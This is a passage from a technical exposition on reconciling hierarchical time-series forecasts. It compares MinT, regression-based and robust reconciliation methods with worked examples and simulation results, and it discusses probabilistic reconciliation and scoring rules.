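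To compare it with MinT, let J be the matrix that picks out the bottom-level forecasts, let V = E[ŷŷ'], and let H = E[(b − Jŷ)ŷ'], the average products of the bottom-level errors with the forecasts. Then

- MinT: G = J + HU(U'VU)⁻¹U'
- MinT-U: G = J + HV⁻¹

MinT and MinT-U both start from the bottom-level base forecasts and add a predicted error. MinT predicts the error from the n − m incoherences, which are particular combinations of the forecasts, while MinT-U predicts it from all n forecasts. More information can't make a best linear prediction worse, so the expected squared error under MinT-U is never higher than under MinT.

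In matrix terms, the bottom-level error matrix under MinT exceeds the one under MinT-U by

H[V⁻¹ − U(U'VU)⁻¹U']H'.

The matrix in square brackets equals V^(−1/2)(I − Q)V^(−1/2), where Q is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of V^(1/2)U. Since I − Q is also an orthogonal projection, the difference has no negative diagonal entries. Multiplying by S and S' extends the result to the sums, so MinT-U is at least as accurate on average for every series.

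### A worked comparison

Suppose that the outcomes of A and B vary independently around long-run averages of 32 and 42, each with a variance of 8. Let each base forecast equal the outcome plus independent noise, with variances of 16 for Total and 4 for A and B. The base forecasts are then unbiased and W = diag(16, 4, 4), as in earlier examples. Let MinT-U include an intercept, which makes it work with deviations from the long-run averages. The results for two sets of base forecasts are:

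| Base forecasts | MinT | MinT-U |
|---|---|---|
| (100, 40, 50) | (93.33, 41.67, 51.67) | (88.5, 39.25, 49.25) |
| (90, 40, 50) | (90, 40, 50) | (86, 38, 48) |

MinT-U lowers the forecasts in the second row although they already add up. All three are above their long-run averages of 74, 32 and 42, and part of that excess is probably noise, so MinT-U moves them a quarter of the way back toward those averages. In this example, the sum of expected squared errors is 8.67 for MinT-U and 12 for MinT.

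The improvement over MinT comes entirely from allowing some bias. The MinT-U forecasts are right on average over all occasions, but too low on average when sales are high and too high when sales are low. A projection can't improve on MinT this way, because it has to be unbiased for every β.

### Different forecasters, different information

According to Nguyen and colleagues, the scope for such gains depends on what the forecasters know. The mean of Total given any set of information equals the sum of the means of A and B given the same information. So if all the forecasters had the same information and used it perfectly, their forecasts would add up. Incoherence is a sign that they did not, but forecasts can add up even when each lacks information that another contains.

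Their method, information combination (IComb), regresses every series, including the sums, on all the base forecasts. Its predictions add up without a constraint. If the rows of Y are past outcomes and the rows of X are past base forecasts, the coefficient matrix is B = (X'X)⁻¹X'Y. Every past outcome is coherent, so YU = 0. It follows that BU = 0, so the predictions are coherent too. This works for any predictors as long as every series has the same ones, so a forecaster can add a second set of forecasts or a constant. Without further changes, IComb is the same as the sample version of MinT-U.

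A simulation with the common-factor model shows how much the information matters. The factor carries over 60% of its value from one period to the next. At first, each base forecast is the best possible one given the history of its own series. In a second case, the forecaster of B also knows the next value of the factor, much as a finance ministry might know its payment schedule when it forecasts government spending. The sums of mean squared errors over 10,000 forecasts, with no errors from estimating the forecasting models, were:

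| Information behind the base forecasts | Base | OLS | MinT | IComb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own history only | 8.600 | 8.583 | 8.569 | 8.484 |
| Forecaster of B also knows the factor | 7.776 | 7.508 | 4.343 | 3.952 |

In the first case, IComb reduces the error by only 1.3% and MinT by only 0.4%. In the second, both methods cut it by almost half, and IComb reaches the theoretical minimum of 4, apart from simulation noise. The forecast for B is also the best forecast for A in that case, because A and B depend on the factor in the same way. The ideal rule therefore uses only F_B, turning (F_Total, F_A, F_B) into (2F_B, F_B, F_B). MinT does not reach the minimum because it gets information about the forecast for B only through the incoherence, where the errors of the other forecasts obscure it.

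### Too many coefficients

These results assume the forecaster knows the best coefficients or has enough data to estimate them well. For a hierarchy of Australia and its seven states and territories, Wickramasuriya counts 56 coefficients for MinT-U and 7 for MinT. Because the base forecasts almost add up, they are also nearly collinear, which makes the separate coefficients hard to estimate. If they add up exactly, X'X has no inverse and many G fit the past data equally well. The sample version of MinT-U can do much worse than MinT when there is little past data.

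The usual remedy is to penalise large coefficients, which lowers their variance but adds some bias. Ben Taieb and Koo first apply a lasso penalty, which sets many entries of G to zero. This also pulls the forecasts towards zero, so it is poorly suited to positive quantities such as sales. They also try penalising the distance between G and the bottom-up matrix J. With no penalty this method is ERM, and with a very heavy penalty it is bottom-up forecasting, so the size of the penalty determines how far the rule may depart from a projection. They chose J partly because it has the fewest non-zero entries of any G that satisfies GS = I.

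Nguyen and colleagues use either a ridge penalty, which shrinks all coefficients without removing any, or a lasso that removes a base forecast from every equation at once. The forecasts still add up with both methods, but ridge requires the same penalty in every equation. With separate penalties, the coefficients for Total would no longer equal the sum of those for A and B.

### A guarantee for each outcome or a gain on average

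Panagiotelis and colleagues prefer to correct the bias and keep the projection, because other linear rules lose the guarantee that the squared error falls for every outcome. Wickramasuriya replies that dropping GS = I can still improve accuracy on average. Both claims are correct. The guarantee applies to each outcome, with error measured in the distance that defines the projection, whereas the theorem about MinT-U applies to the average over many occasions and requires the means, variances and covariances to stay the same.

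The error of a linear rule without an intercept shows what the forecaster gives up:

y − ỹ = SGe + (S − SGS)b.

For a projection, the last term is zero, so the reconciled error depends only on the base errors, and reconciliation leaves perfect base forecasts unchanged. For any other rule, the error also depends on the outcome. In the worked comparison, if the base forecasts (90, 40, 50) are exactly right, MinT-U raises the sum of squared errors from 0 to 24.

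The error grows as the series move away from their old averages. Suppose the market doubles and the base forecasts correctly predict (180, 80, 100). MinT-U, with coefficients from the earlier period, gives about (153.5, 68.4, 85.1). Wickramasuriya therefore limits the method to series whose means and covariances are stable over time. For series with trends, Nguyen and colleagues suggest shrinking the forecasts towards the latest value plus an average change instead of a historical mean. This reduces the problem when levels drift, but a sudden change in the series' behaviour can still make the regression inaccurate.

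The choice therefore depends on how long and how stable the record is. A forecaster with a few years of data on a changing market has good reason to keep the projection, while a long and stable record, or a base forecast with inside information, favours regression. The projection itself can also be learned from data. Tsiourvas, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Projection for Forecast Reconciliation of Hierarchical Time Series*, learn the direction of an oblique projection, which keeps unbiased forecasts unbiased. But a projection does not change forecasts that already add up, so in that case the method can't use information like that in the forecast for B.

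## Estimating the error covariance, and the accuracy measured

If the forecaster knows W, MinT does not make any series less accurate on average. In practice the forecaster has to estimate W from past errors, and a poor estimate can reduce accuracy by more than reconciliation improves it.

### From past errors to a matrix

For each past period t, the forecaster compares the one-step-ahead forecasts with the outcomes and records the errors of all n series as a vector e_t. With T such vectors, the sample covariance matrix is

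Ŵ = (e₁e₁' + … + e_Te_T') / T.

Some versions subtract the mean error first. Li and colleagues note that forecasters usually compute e_t on the same data they used to fit their models. These errors tend to be smaller than real forecast errors. This does not affect the projection if the errors are too small by the same factor in every series, because a common factor cancels.

The more serious problem is the number of series. Suppose there are three series but only two past error vectors, (−4, 2, 4) and (2, 1, −2). The errors of Total and B summed to zero both times, so Ŵ gives that sum a variance of zero, as if Total + B could be forecast perfectly. A matrix that gives some combination of series zero variance has no inverse, and at least one such combination exists whenever the number of series, n, exceeds the number of past error vectors, T.

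The constraint formula is less demanding because it inverts only U'ŴU, the sample covariance matrix of the incoherences. This matrix is invertible only if there are at least as many past errors as constraints. The tourism data with 555 series has 251 constraints, but the version that Tsiourvas and colleagues use has only 228 observations, so both formulas fail.

### Shrinking towards the diagonal

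The usual remedy is to shrink the covariances towards zero. If D is the diagonal of Ŵ, the shrinkage estimate is

**Ŵ_shrink = δD + (1 − δ)Ŵ,**

where δ is between 0 and 1. The variances stay the same and every covariance shrinks by the factor 1 − δ. Setting δ = 0 gives MinT with the sample matrix, and δ = 1 gives WLS by variance. Any δ above zero makes the matrix invertible, because D gives every combination of series a positive variance.

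In the earlier example, the error variances are 16, 4 and 4, and Total has covariances of 6 with A and 2 with B. Setting δ = 0.5 halves the covariances to 3 and 1, so Ŵ_shrink U = (12, −1, −3) and the reconciled forecasts are (92.5, 40.63, 51.88). These lie between the WLS forecasts (93.33, 41.67, 51.67) and those from the full matrix (90, 37.5, 52.5).

A common rule for δ, from Schäfer and Strimmer, divides the sum of the sampling variances of the estimated correlations by the sum of the squared correlations. Shrinkage is therefore stronger when the correlations are small and noisy than when they are strong and well measured.

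### One matrix for every horizon

Forecasters often need forecasts several periods ahead, but have far fewer independent errors for estimating the covariance matrix at those horizons. The standard shortcut is to assume that the h-step matrix is a multiple of the one-step matrix, W_h = k_h W₁. Then k_h cancels, so the same projection applies at every horizon.

This assumption fails when uncertainty grows faster in some series than in others. Suppose the one-step error variances are 8 for Total and 4 each for A and B. If A drifts while B fluctuates around a fixed level, the four-step variances might be 20, 16 and 4. With uncorrelated errors, the one-step weights turn the forecasts (100, 40, 50) into (95, 42.5, 52.5), while the correct four-step weights give (95, 44, 51).

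### A simulation with 43 series

The simulation by Wickramasuriya mentioned earlier, with 36 bottom-level series, six groups and a total, also shows how much accuracy is lost by estimating the error covariance. It covered two cases with 1,000 runs each, and each run generated 101 observations and held back the last one as a test. In the first case, none of the correlations between bottom-level errors were negative, and in the second, some were positive and some negative.

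The table gives the change in mean squared error relative to the base forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements. Here, MinT-U is the version that estimates its coefficients from past data.

| Method | Total | Six groups | Bottom level | All series | All series, mixed correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | −18.2% | +20.3% | 0.0% | −4.6% | −17.4% |
| OLS | −9.6% | +6.3% | −3.7% | −4.3% | −6.4% |
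| WLS by variance | −26.2% | +4.8% | −4.8% | −14.0% | −28.8% |
| MinT, sample matrix | −25.5% | +3.4% | −11.1% | −15.1% | −34.3% |
| MinT, shrinkage | −28.0% | +0.9% | −11.2% | −17.3% | −35.0% |
| MinT-U | +4.1% | +32.3% | −11.1% | +9.2% | −36.7% |

The first four columns cover non-negative correlations, where all six methods made the group forecasts worse. In theory, this cannot happen with MinT or MinT-U when the forecaster knows the true averages, though it can with the other three methods. The increases in error of 3.4% for MinT with the sample matrix and 32.3% for MinT-U are therefore mostly due to estimation. The 0.9% increase with shrinkage is small enough to be partly chance.

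MinT-U overfits the most because it estimates the most coefficients. For each bottom-level series, it fits 43 coefficients to 100 observations, while MinT fits seven, one for each constraint. MinT-U cut the squared error by 87.5% on the data used for fitting, far more than any other method, but raised it by 9.2% on new data.

Wickramasuriya repeated the simulation with 301 and 501 observations. The changes for all series were:

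| Method | Non-negative, 301 | Non-negative, 501 | Mixed, 301 | Mixed, 501 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | −3.7% | −3.7% | −6.2% | −5.8% |
| WLS by variance | −13.0% | −15.5% | −27.3% | −27.7% |
| MinT, sample matrix | −19.5% | −23.5% | −36.4% | −37.9% |
| MinT, shrinkage | −19.3% | −23.0% | −36.0% | −37.7% |
| MinT-U | −25.3% | −31.0% | −58.0% | −61.0% |

With more data, the ranking of the methods matches the theory. Shrinkage no longer helps, and MinT-U becomes the best method by a wide margin. With 501 observations and non-negative correlations, both versions of MinT also improve the group forecasts, by 1.5% and 1.3%, and MinT-U improves them by 10.1%. OLS, WLS and bottom-up still make the group forecasts worse, by 9.1%, 7.3% and 22.4%, because they use the wrong W at any sample size.

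### The tourism test

Real series rarely behave as well as simulated ones. Wickramasuriya also forecast the number of nights that Australians spent away from home, using monthly data from 1998 to 2019. One hierarchy divides the national total by four purposes of travel, and the other by seven states and territories. The study removed seasonality and, where necessary, trends, fitted models to 120 months, forecast the next month, and moved the window forward one month at a time. The changes in squared error for all series were:

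| Method | By purpose | By state |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | −6.0% | −2.0% |
| OLS | −0.5% | −0.4% |
| WLS by variance | −3.1% | −1.9% |
| MinT, sample matrix | −2.4% | +2.5% |
| MinT, shrinkage | −3.0% | −0.9% |
| MinT-U | −6.4% | +5.9% |

The gains are much smaller than in the simulation, and bottom-up forecasting, which estimates no covariances, comes second in the first hierarchy and first in the second. Wickramasuriya suggests that the bottom-level series have clear patterns with little noise, so the forecast for the total adds little to them. MinT-U wins narrowly on the first hierarchy but makes the forecasts for every series in the second worse, with errors up 12.3% for Tasmania.

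Most of the improvement was in the national total. With shrinkage, MinT improved the forecast of the total in the state hierarchy by 1.7%, but improved the forecasts for none of the seven states. Because OLS weights all series equally, it did worse on small series, raising the squared error by 12.5% for Tasmania and by 21.3% for the "other" purpose of travel.

### Guarding against the worst covariance matrix

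Several recent methods try to limit the damage from a bad estimate. The worst-case method in *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Robust Reconciliation*, described earlier, builds its set of possible matrices M = W⁻¹ from past data. It resamples the past dates 5,000 times, estimates M from each sample, and uses the spread of each entry to set a lower and an upper bound. The method then chooses the G that minimises

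Σ (y_t − SGŷ_t)'M(y_t − SGŷ_t)

for the worst M within the bounds. It does not require GS = I, so the result need not be a projection.

The paper's introduction mentions five datasets, but its results cover four. The table gives the root mean squared error (RMSE) as a multiple of the base forecasts' RMSE, so numbers below 1 are improvements. The bottom-level figures are averages over series.

| Data | Series | Past observations | Total, MinT | Total, robust | Bottom, MinT | Bottom, robust |
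|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian births | 10 | 516 | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.989 | 0.973 |
| Walmart sales | 14 | 261 | 0.967 | 0.817 | 0.872 | 0.751 |
| Swiss electricity | 31 | 353 | 1.050 | 0.946 | 1.021 | 1.013 |
| Australian tourism | 35 | 68 | 0.698 | 0.519 | 0.606 | 0.844 |

The robust method forecast the total better than MinT on all four datasets, but did much worse on the bottom level of the tourism data. The paper argues that this happened because the estimated covariance matrix was already close to the true one, which left little estimation error to guard against. Such a close estimate is hard to believe with 68 observations of 35 series.

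The mathematics suggests a different reason. Past outcomes add up, so each reconciled error equals S(b_t − Gŷ_t), where b_t holds the bottom-level outcomes. Let G* be the matrix from an ordinary regression of b_t on all the base forecasts. Any other G adds

(G − G*)(Σ ŷ_tŷ_t')(G − G*)'

to the summed products of bottom-level errors, and this addition cannot lower the loss for any M. G* is therefore the best choice for every M in the set, including the worst one, whatever the bounds are. But G* is the sample version of MinT-U, which needs a long record. On this reading, the method does badly on the tourism data because it has fewer than two observations for each coefficient in an equation. The births data has more than 50.

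Each dataset also has only one test period, and the shortest is 19 days, so luck may account for some of the differences.

### Losses that tolerate a bad forecast

A single very bad base forecast can also make the others worse. Suppose A is the sum of A1 and A2, B is the sum of B1 and B2, and all seven base forecasts are exactly right except the one for A, which is 10 too high. OLS lowers the forecast for A by only 5.24 and makes the six correct forecasts wrong. Total becomes 2.86 too high, and A1 and A2 each become 2.38 too high.

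Minimising the sum of absolute changes gives a better result. Lowering A by 10 restores coherence with a sum of 10, and any other repair gives a larger sum. For instance, raising A1 by 10 would also require changing Total or a part of B by 10. Minimising the absolute loss therefore corrects A and leaves the other forecasts unchanged.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust optimal reconciliation for hierarchical time series forecasting with M-estimation*, develop this idea for a general class of losses. They standardise the forecasts with W, then minimise the sum of the losses on the changes. Squared loss gives MinT. The Huber loss is quadratic for small changes and linear for large ones. The algorithm uses a sequence of projections. After each one, it increases the entries of M⁻¹ for series that moved far, so these series absorb more of the incoherence in the next round.

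They tested the method on simulated hierarchies, with 180 observations for fitting, 12 for testing and 1,000 runs. In the first three rows below, three of the nine bottom-level series have irregular errors. In the last row, all errors are normal and there are 50 bottom-level series. The figures are changes in RMSE relative to the base forecasts.

| Errors | One step, MinT with shrinkage | One step, absolute loss | 12 steps, MinT with shrinkage | 12 steps, absolute loss |
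|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal with 10% outliers | −0.74% | −0.75% | −2.37% | −2.41% |
| Heavy tails (t, 3 degrees of freedom) | −0.71% | −0.83% | −2.02% | −2.37% |
| Extreme tails (Cauchy) | −1.70% | −2.62% | −0.83% | −1.39% |
| Normal | −1.23% | −0.83% | −2.27% | −2.28% |

The 12-step columns average over the next 12 periods. The absolute loss in this table uses equal weights, so it needs no estimate of W, yet it roughly matches or beats MinT in every case except one-step forecasts with normal errors. The differences are small, though, and the Cauchy row is hard to interpret because that distribution has no finite variance, so a few extreme runs can dominate the average.

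A bad estimate of W can still reduce accuracy under the absolute loss. When Wang and colleagues combined this loss with the sample covariance matrix, the 12-step RMSE in the outlier case rose by 71%.

### Penalising the combination weights

Li and colleagues stabilise the combination weights described earlier by penalising deviations from equal weights. Penalising squared deviations pulls all the weights gradually towards equality, while penalising absolute deviations can make some of them exactly equal. They choose the strength of the penalty using a holdout sample.

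Solving for all the weights together gives the same results as solving for each bottom-level series separately when there is no penalty, as described earlier, but the results can differ when there is one. Solving separately ignores the covariances between the candidate forecasts of different series, and many of the estimates of those covariances are noisy.

They also propose a different target for shrinkage. Instead of setting covariances to zero, they assume that one common factor drives all the errors:

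error of series i = γ_i + β_i f + independent noise.

The covariance of two series' errors is then β_iβ_j times the variance of f. This model keeps the errors' tendency to rise and fall together, which a diagonal target removes, but needs only a few parameters per series.

The first test uses 366 days of Australian electricity generation by energy source, with 23 series and forecasts up to seven days ahead. The second uses 163 months of Australian unemployment by state and duration of job search, with 63 series and forecasts up to 12 months ahead. The average RMSE over all series was:

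| Method | Electricity | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 11.58 | 24.84 |
| Bottom-up | 12.12 | 31.56 |
| OLS | 11.39 | 22.95 |
| MinT, sample matrix | 11.16 | 24.14 |
| MinT, shrinkage to the diagonal | 11.09 | 24.74 |
| Sample matrix, absolute penalty, solved separately | 11.10 | 22.62 |
| Shrinkage to the factor model | 11.08 | 22.60 |
| Factor model, absolute penalty, solved separately | 11.07 | 22.34 |

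The penalty helps most when the covariance estimate is poor. On the unemployment data, it lowers the RMSE by 6% with the sample matrix but by only about 1% with the factor model. On the electricity data, the best variant scored 11.06, only 0.3% better than ordinary shrinkage. Li and colleagues compared 20 variants, so the best one probably did a little better on the test data than it would on new data.

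The unemployment results also show how far accuracy in practice can fall short of MinT's guarantee, which assumes a known W. The base forecast for total national unemployment had an RMSE of 115.6. Every reconciliation method was less accurate, with an RMSE of 127.7 for OLS, 148.8 for MinT with shrinkage and 197.3 for bottom-up.

### Learning the projection inside a neural network

The methods so far produce the base forecasts and then choose the projection. Tsiourvas and colleagues instead use a neural network that produces the n base forecasts and a final layer that multiplies them by SG. Training adjusts the network and G together to reduce the error of the reconciled forecasts, so the forecaster does not have to estimate W.

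Tsiourvas and colleagues keep SG a projection in two ways. One learns a positive definite matrix M and calculates G = (S'MS)⁻¹S'M. The other learns the entries of G directly, with a heavy penalty on any departure from GS = I. Both can produce the same projections, because every projection onto the coherent subspace is a nearest-point map for some M. Tsiourvas and colleagues describe the second as more flexible, but any difference in accuracy must come from the training.

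They tested two neural forecasters, TimesNet and Autoformer, on five datasets with 57 to 555 series. The RMSEs with TimesNet, averaged over ten training runs, were:

| Method | Labour | Traffic | Wikipedia views | Tourism | Large tourism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 11.32 | 2.21 | 619.1 | 419.2 | 113.8 |
| Bottom-up | 10.58 | 2.38 | 620.6 | 419.9 | 128.1 |
| MinT, shrinkage | 10.99 | 2.35 | 623.0 | 416.5 | 117.4 |
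| Regression without constraints | 22.73 | 2.47 | 646.1 | 586.2 | 188.8 |
| Trained with a fixed orthogonal projection | 10.51 | 2.20 | 617.9 | 422.8 | 112.3 |
| Learned M | 10.22 | 2.18 | 615.4 | 419.6 | 111.5 |
| Learned G | 10.12 | 2.14 | 614.0 | 414.3 | 110.8 |

A learned projection was the most accurate method on all five datasets with both forecasters. This is unlikely to be pure chance, but the margins are modest. With TimesNet, learning G lowers the RMSE by 0.6% to 3.7% compared with training around a fixed orthogonal projection, and each of these gains is smaller than the standard deviation across the ten runs. The ten runs also share a single test period for each dataset, which is only one time step for the traffic and Wikipedia data.

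The unconstrained regression, which is Ben Taieb and Koo's method without a penalty, had by far the worst results on three of the datasets. This agrees with Wickramasuriya's finding that estimating many free coefficients requires a long record.

### Bottom-up forecasts across time

Bottom-up forecasting did well on both tourism hierarchies but badly on the unemployment data. In theory, it is better justified when the data are split by time period than by region. Each regional forecast usually relies only on its own region's history, and the national forecast may add information. The annual history is just the sum of the quarterly history, so a forecaster with the quarterly data already has all the information in the annual series.

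If the quarterly forecasts make the best possible use of that history, their errors are uncorrelated with anything the forecaster can calculate from it, including the incoherence. MinT predicts quarterly errors from the incoherence, so with the true W it then predicts zero error and leaves the quarterly forecasts unchanged. It therefore gives the same forecasts as bottom-up, and estimating W can only add noise.

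For example, suppose each half-year's value is 0.8 times the previous one plus independent noise with variance 1. Forecasting the next two half-years and adding them gives an annual error variance of 1.8² + 1² = 4.24. The best forecast from past annual totals alone has an error variance of about 4.75, or 12% more.

The argument assumes that the quarterly model is right. If its form is wrong or its parameters are poorly known, the annual totals may show a trend that quarterly noise hides. Managers may also know things about the coming year that past data don't contain. Athanasopoulos and colleagues found that temporal hierarchies improve accuracy most when the model is more uncertain.

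### Software and scale

Standard software covers most of these methods. In R, the hts and FoReco packages implement OLS, WLS and MinT with shrinkage, and Wang and colleagues distribute the RoME package for their robust losses. In Python, the HierarchicalForecast library offers the main linear methods.

The projection itself scales well if W is diagonal. Wickramasuriya cites a 2017 simulation that reconciled nearly 5.5 million series in under 10 minutes. A full covariance matrix for that many series would have about 15 trillion distinct entries. The robust optimisation method, by contrast, took tens of seconds for hierarchies of at most 35 series, and the paper describes it as impractical for very large ones.

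## Reconciling whole continuous distributions

The methods so far reconcile a single forecast value for each series. A forecaster who also wants to know how much the outcomes may differ from those values needs a joint probability distribution over all the series, and that distribution should satisfy the constraints too.

### Coherent distributions

A distribution is coherent if all its probability lies on the coherent subspace, so that every set of values drawn from it adds up. Panagiotelis, Gamakumara and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation*, build such a distribution by starting with any joint distribution for the bottom-level series and multiplying each possible vector b of bottom-level values by S. For the three-series hierarchy, the points (A + B, A, B) all lie on the plane, and the probability of any region of the plane is the probability of the pairs (A, B)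 that map into it.

Forecast distributions can be incoherent even when their means add up. Suppose the three forecasters issue independent normal distributions for Total, A and B with means 90, 40 and 50 and variances 16, 4 and 4. The difference Total − A − B has a variance of 16 + 4 + 4 = 24, so a typical draw misses the constraint by about 5. The variances also conflict, because independent forecasts for A and B imply a variance of 8 for Total, not 16. Lowering the variance of Total to 8 would remove this conflict, but a Total drawn independently of A and B would still almost never equal their sum.

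The percentiles of a coherent distribution also don't add up, as the earlier example of shops and their stock levels showed, so reconciling prediction intervals by projecting their endpoints is a mistake. Hu and Kang (2026) prove in *Coherence is not enough* that this method fails for every projection onto the coherent subspace of a hierarchy with two or more bottom-level series. For any percentile except the median, there is a normal base distribution whose projected percentiles differ from the percentiles of the projected distribution.

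Adding up the regions' 95th percentiles can give a poor estimate of the national 95th percentile. One test of this used 85 series of Australian tourism over 28 quarters, with bottom-up reconciliation. The median gap between the sum and the 95th percentile of the reconciled national distribution was 160% of the width of the reconciled 90% interval.

### Mapping: projecting every draw

Panagiotelis and colleagues extend projection from points to distributions. The reconciled probability of a region of the coherent subspace is the base probability of the points the projection moves into that region. In this approach, called mapping, the forecaster draws many points from the base distribution and projects each one. With M⁻¹ = diag(16, 4, 4), for example, the draw (104, 39, 52) becomes (95.33, 41.17, 54.17). Panagiotelis and colleagues prove that the projected points are a sample from the reconciled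 distribution, so the approach works with any method that can simulate base forecasts.

If the base distribution is normal with mean ŷ and covariance W, the reconciled distribution is normal with mean SGŷ and covariance SGWG'S', so no simulation is necessary. This is the same covariance as that of the reconciled errors in the derivation of MinT.

The draws need realistic dependence between the series, because the projection does not supply it. Suppose the errors of A and B each have a variance of 4, and their covariance is 2. The variance of their sum is 12, but a forecaster who draws A and B independently and adds them gets a variance of 8, which makes the interval for Total 18% too narrow.

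Ignoring dependence can also make intervals too wide. In the earlier W, the errors of Total have a covariance of 6 with those of A and 2 with those of B. Under MinT, the reconciled variance of A is 3.5. Applying the same projection to independent draws gives a variance of 7.5.

A simple way to preserve the dependence between series is to pick a past date at random and add that date's whole vector of errors to the base forecasts. Picking a separate date for each series would destroy the dependence. In 2019, Jeon and co-authors proposed sorting each series' draws and matching them by rank, smallest with smallest, before projecting. This is equivalent to projecting percentiles, and it treats all the series as if they rose and fell together. Panagiotelis and colleagues found that it gave significantly worse forecasts of Australian electricity generation than no reconciliation.

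### Conditioning: keeping the coherent slice

The second approach discards the incoherent points instead of moving them. Corani, Azzimonti and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Reconciliation of Hierarchical Forecast via Bayes' Rule*, start with the base distribution of the bottom-level series. They treat the forecast for Total as a noisy measurement of A + B and update the distribution with Bayes' rule.

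In the running example, A and B start with means of 40 and 50 and variances of 4. The update treats the Total forecast of 100 as a measurement of their sum with a noise variance of 16. It raises the two means to 41.67 and 51.67, the same values as MinT.

The same result comes from evaluating the joint base density on the coherent subspace and rescaling it so that the total probability is one:

density of b after conditioning ∝ base density at Sb.

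For most base distributions this has no closed formula. Zambon, Azzimonti and Corani (2022) therefore use importance sampling in *Efficient probabilistic reconciliation of forecasts for real-valued and count time series*. In a three-series hierarchy, they draw pairs (A, B) from the base distributions of A and B, weight each pair by the forecast density of Total at A + B, and resample the pairs in proportion to their weights. In larger hierarchies, the algorithm works upwards through the sums.

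### Why the two agree for normal distributions

Suppose the base distribution is normal with mean ŷ and covariance W. Its density at a coherent point Sb is proportional to

exp(−½(Sb − ŷ)'W⁻¹(Sb − ŷ)).

The exponent contains the squared distance from ŷ to Sb with M = W⁻¹. Let b̃ = Gŷ be the MinT forecast of the bottom level, so that ỹ = Sb̃. Pythagoras's theorem splits the squared distance into

(ỹ − ŷ)'W⁻¹(ỹ − ŷ) + (b − b̃)'S'W⁻¹S(b − b̃).

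The first term does not depend on b, so it disappears when the density is rescaled. The second gives a normal distribution with mean b̃ and covariance (S'W⁻¹S)⁻¹.

Mapping with the MinT projection gives the bottom level the same mean, Gŷ, and the covariance GWG'. Since G = (S'W⁻¹S)⁻¹S'W⁻¹,

**GWG' = (S'W⁻¹S)⁻¹S'W⁻¹WW⁻¹S(S'W⁻¹S)⁻¹ = (S'W⁻¹S)⁻¹.**

Both distributions are normal with the same mean and covariance, so they are identical.

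With W = diag(16, 4, 4), the matrix S'W⁻¹S has rows (5, 1) and (1, 5), all divided by 16. Its inverse has 3.33 on the diagonal and −0.67 off it. Adding the two variances and twice the covariance gives Total a variance of 3.33 + 3.33 − 1.33 = 5.33. The full covariance matrix of the reconciled distribution is:

| | Total | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 5.33 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| A | 2.67 | 3.33 | −0.67 |
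| B | 2.67 | −0.67 | 3.33 |

The variances fall from 16, 4 and 4 because each reconciled forecast uses all three original forecasts. A and B were independent, but their covariance is now negative because the forecast for Total provides information about their sum. If A turns out higher than expected, B is more likely to be lower.

### Where they differ

The equivalence requires the projection to use the covariance of the base distribution. In this example, mapping with OLS gives Total a variance of 8, while conditioning still gives 5.33. With conditioning, the forecaster does not choose weights, because the base distribution determines the result.

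Mapping and conditioning generally give different results when the base distribution is not normal, even with matching weights. Mapping collects all the probability along each line of projection, including probability far from the plane, while conditioning uses only the density on the plane.

Suppose the forecaster of A is unsure whether a contract will come through, so the forecast for A is an even mixture of two normal distributions, with means 40 and 50 and variances of 4. The forecast for B has a mean of 50 and a variance of 4, the forecast for Total has a mean of 100 and a variance of 16, and all three forecasts are independent. The forecasts agree if A is near 50, but if A is near 40, A and B sum to about 10 less than Total.

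Mapping with M⁻¹ = diag(16, 4, 4) moves the lower peak of A from 40 to 41.67 and leaves the upper one at 50, with half the probability on each. Other weights would move the peaks elsewhere, but each would still hold half the draws. Conditioning also puts the peaks at 41.67 and 50, but it gives the upper one 89% of the probability, because a Total near 100 makes it much more likely that the contract comes through.

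This makes conditioning the better use of the evidence if the base distributions are right, but it also makes the result depend on their tails when the forecasts disagree. Suppose the forecasts for Total, A and B are uniform distributions that extend 2 units either side of 100, 40 and 50. A and B then sum to at most 94, while Total is at least 98. The base density is zero everywhere on the coherent plane, so conditioning is impossible, but mapping still gives an answer.

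Conditioning and projection may give nearly the same result when skewness is mild. In Hu and Kang's example, two stores have independent, skewed (gamma) demands with means of 40 and 60 and variances of 400 and 100, and management fixes the total at 85. Conditioning on that total gives mean demands of 27.5 and 57.5, and the projection weighted by the variances gives 28 and 57.

### Judging distributions

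Forecasters often judge a distribution by its log score, which is minus the logarithm of the density it gives to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better. A score is proper if no distribution has a better expected score than the true one. Panagiotelis and colleagues prove that the log score is not proper when used to compare coherent distributions with incoherent ones.

To see why, suppose we add independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to Total in the true distribution, which is coherent. The new distribution is incoherent and therefore wrong. But its density at any coherent outcome is the density of A and B multiplied by the density of the noise at zero, which is about 40. Its log score is therefore always 3.7 lower (better) than that of the true distribution, and smaller noise would increase the advantage.

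The comparison goes wrong because the coherent distribution has a density over two dimensions and the incoherent one a density over three, so the result depends on the units of measurement. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 units, the incoherent forecast loses by 2.5 when sales are in single units but wins by 4.4 when they are in thousands.

The log score works well for comparing two coherent distributions because scoring the whole hierarchy instead of the bottom level changes both scores by the same constant, which leaves their ranking unchanged. *Probabilistic forecast reconciliation under the Gaussian framework* proves that the MinT projection minimises the log score when the base distribution is normal, and that it scores better than OLS on each series. The second result follows from the variances because, if W is correct, the expected log score of a normal forecast rises with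 the logarithm of its variance. For example, reducing the variance of Total from 8 under OLS to 5.33 under MinT lowers the score by 0.2.

The energy score allows comparisons between coherent and incoherent distributions. For an outcome y and two independent draws x and x* from the forecast distribution, it is

E‖x − y‖ − ½E‖x − x*‖,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary distance. The first term is the average distance from the draws to the outcome. The second gives credit for spread, so that a forecaster does not gain by claiming too much certainty. The score is proper and depends on distances instead of densities, so it does not matter whether the draws lie on the plane. Panagiotelis and colleagues recommend computing it on the whole hierarchy, because the ranking of two coherent forecasts can change if only the bottom level counts.

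### Training the weights on a score

A forecaster can also choose the reconciliation rule by how well its distributions score on past data. Panagiotelis and colleagues do this for rules of the form

ỹ = S(d + Gŷ),

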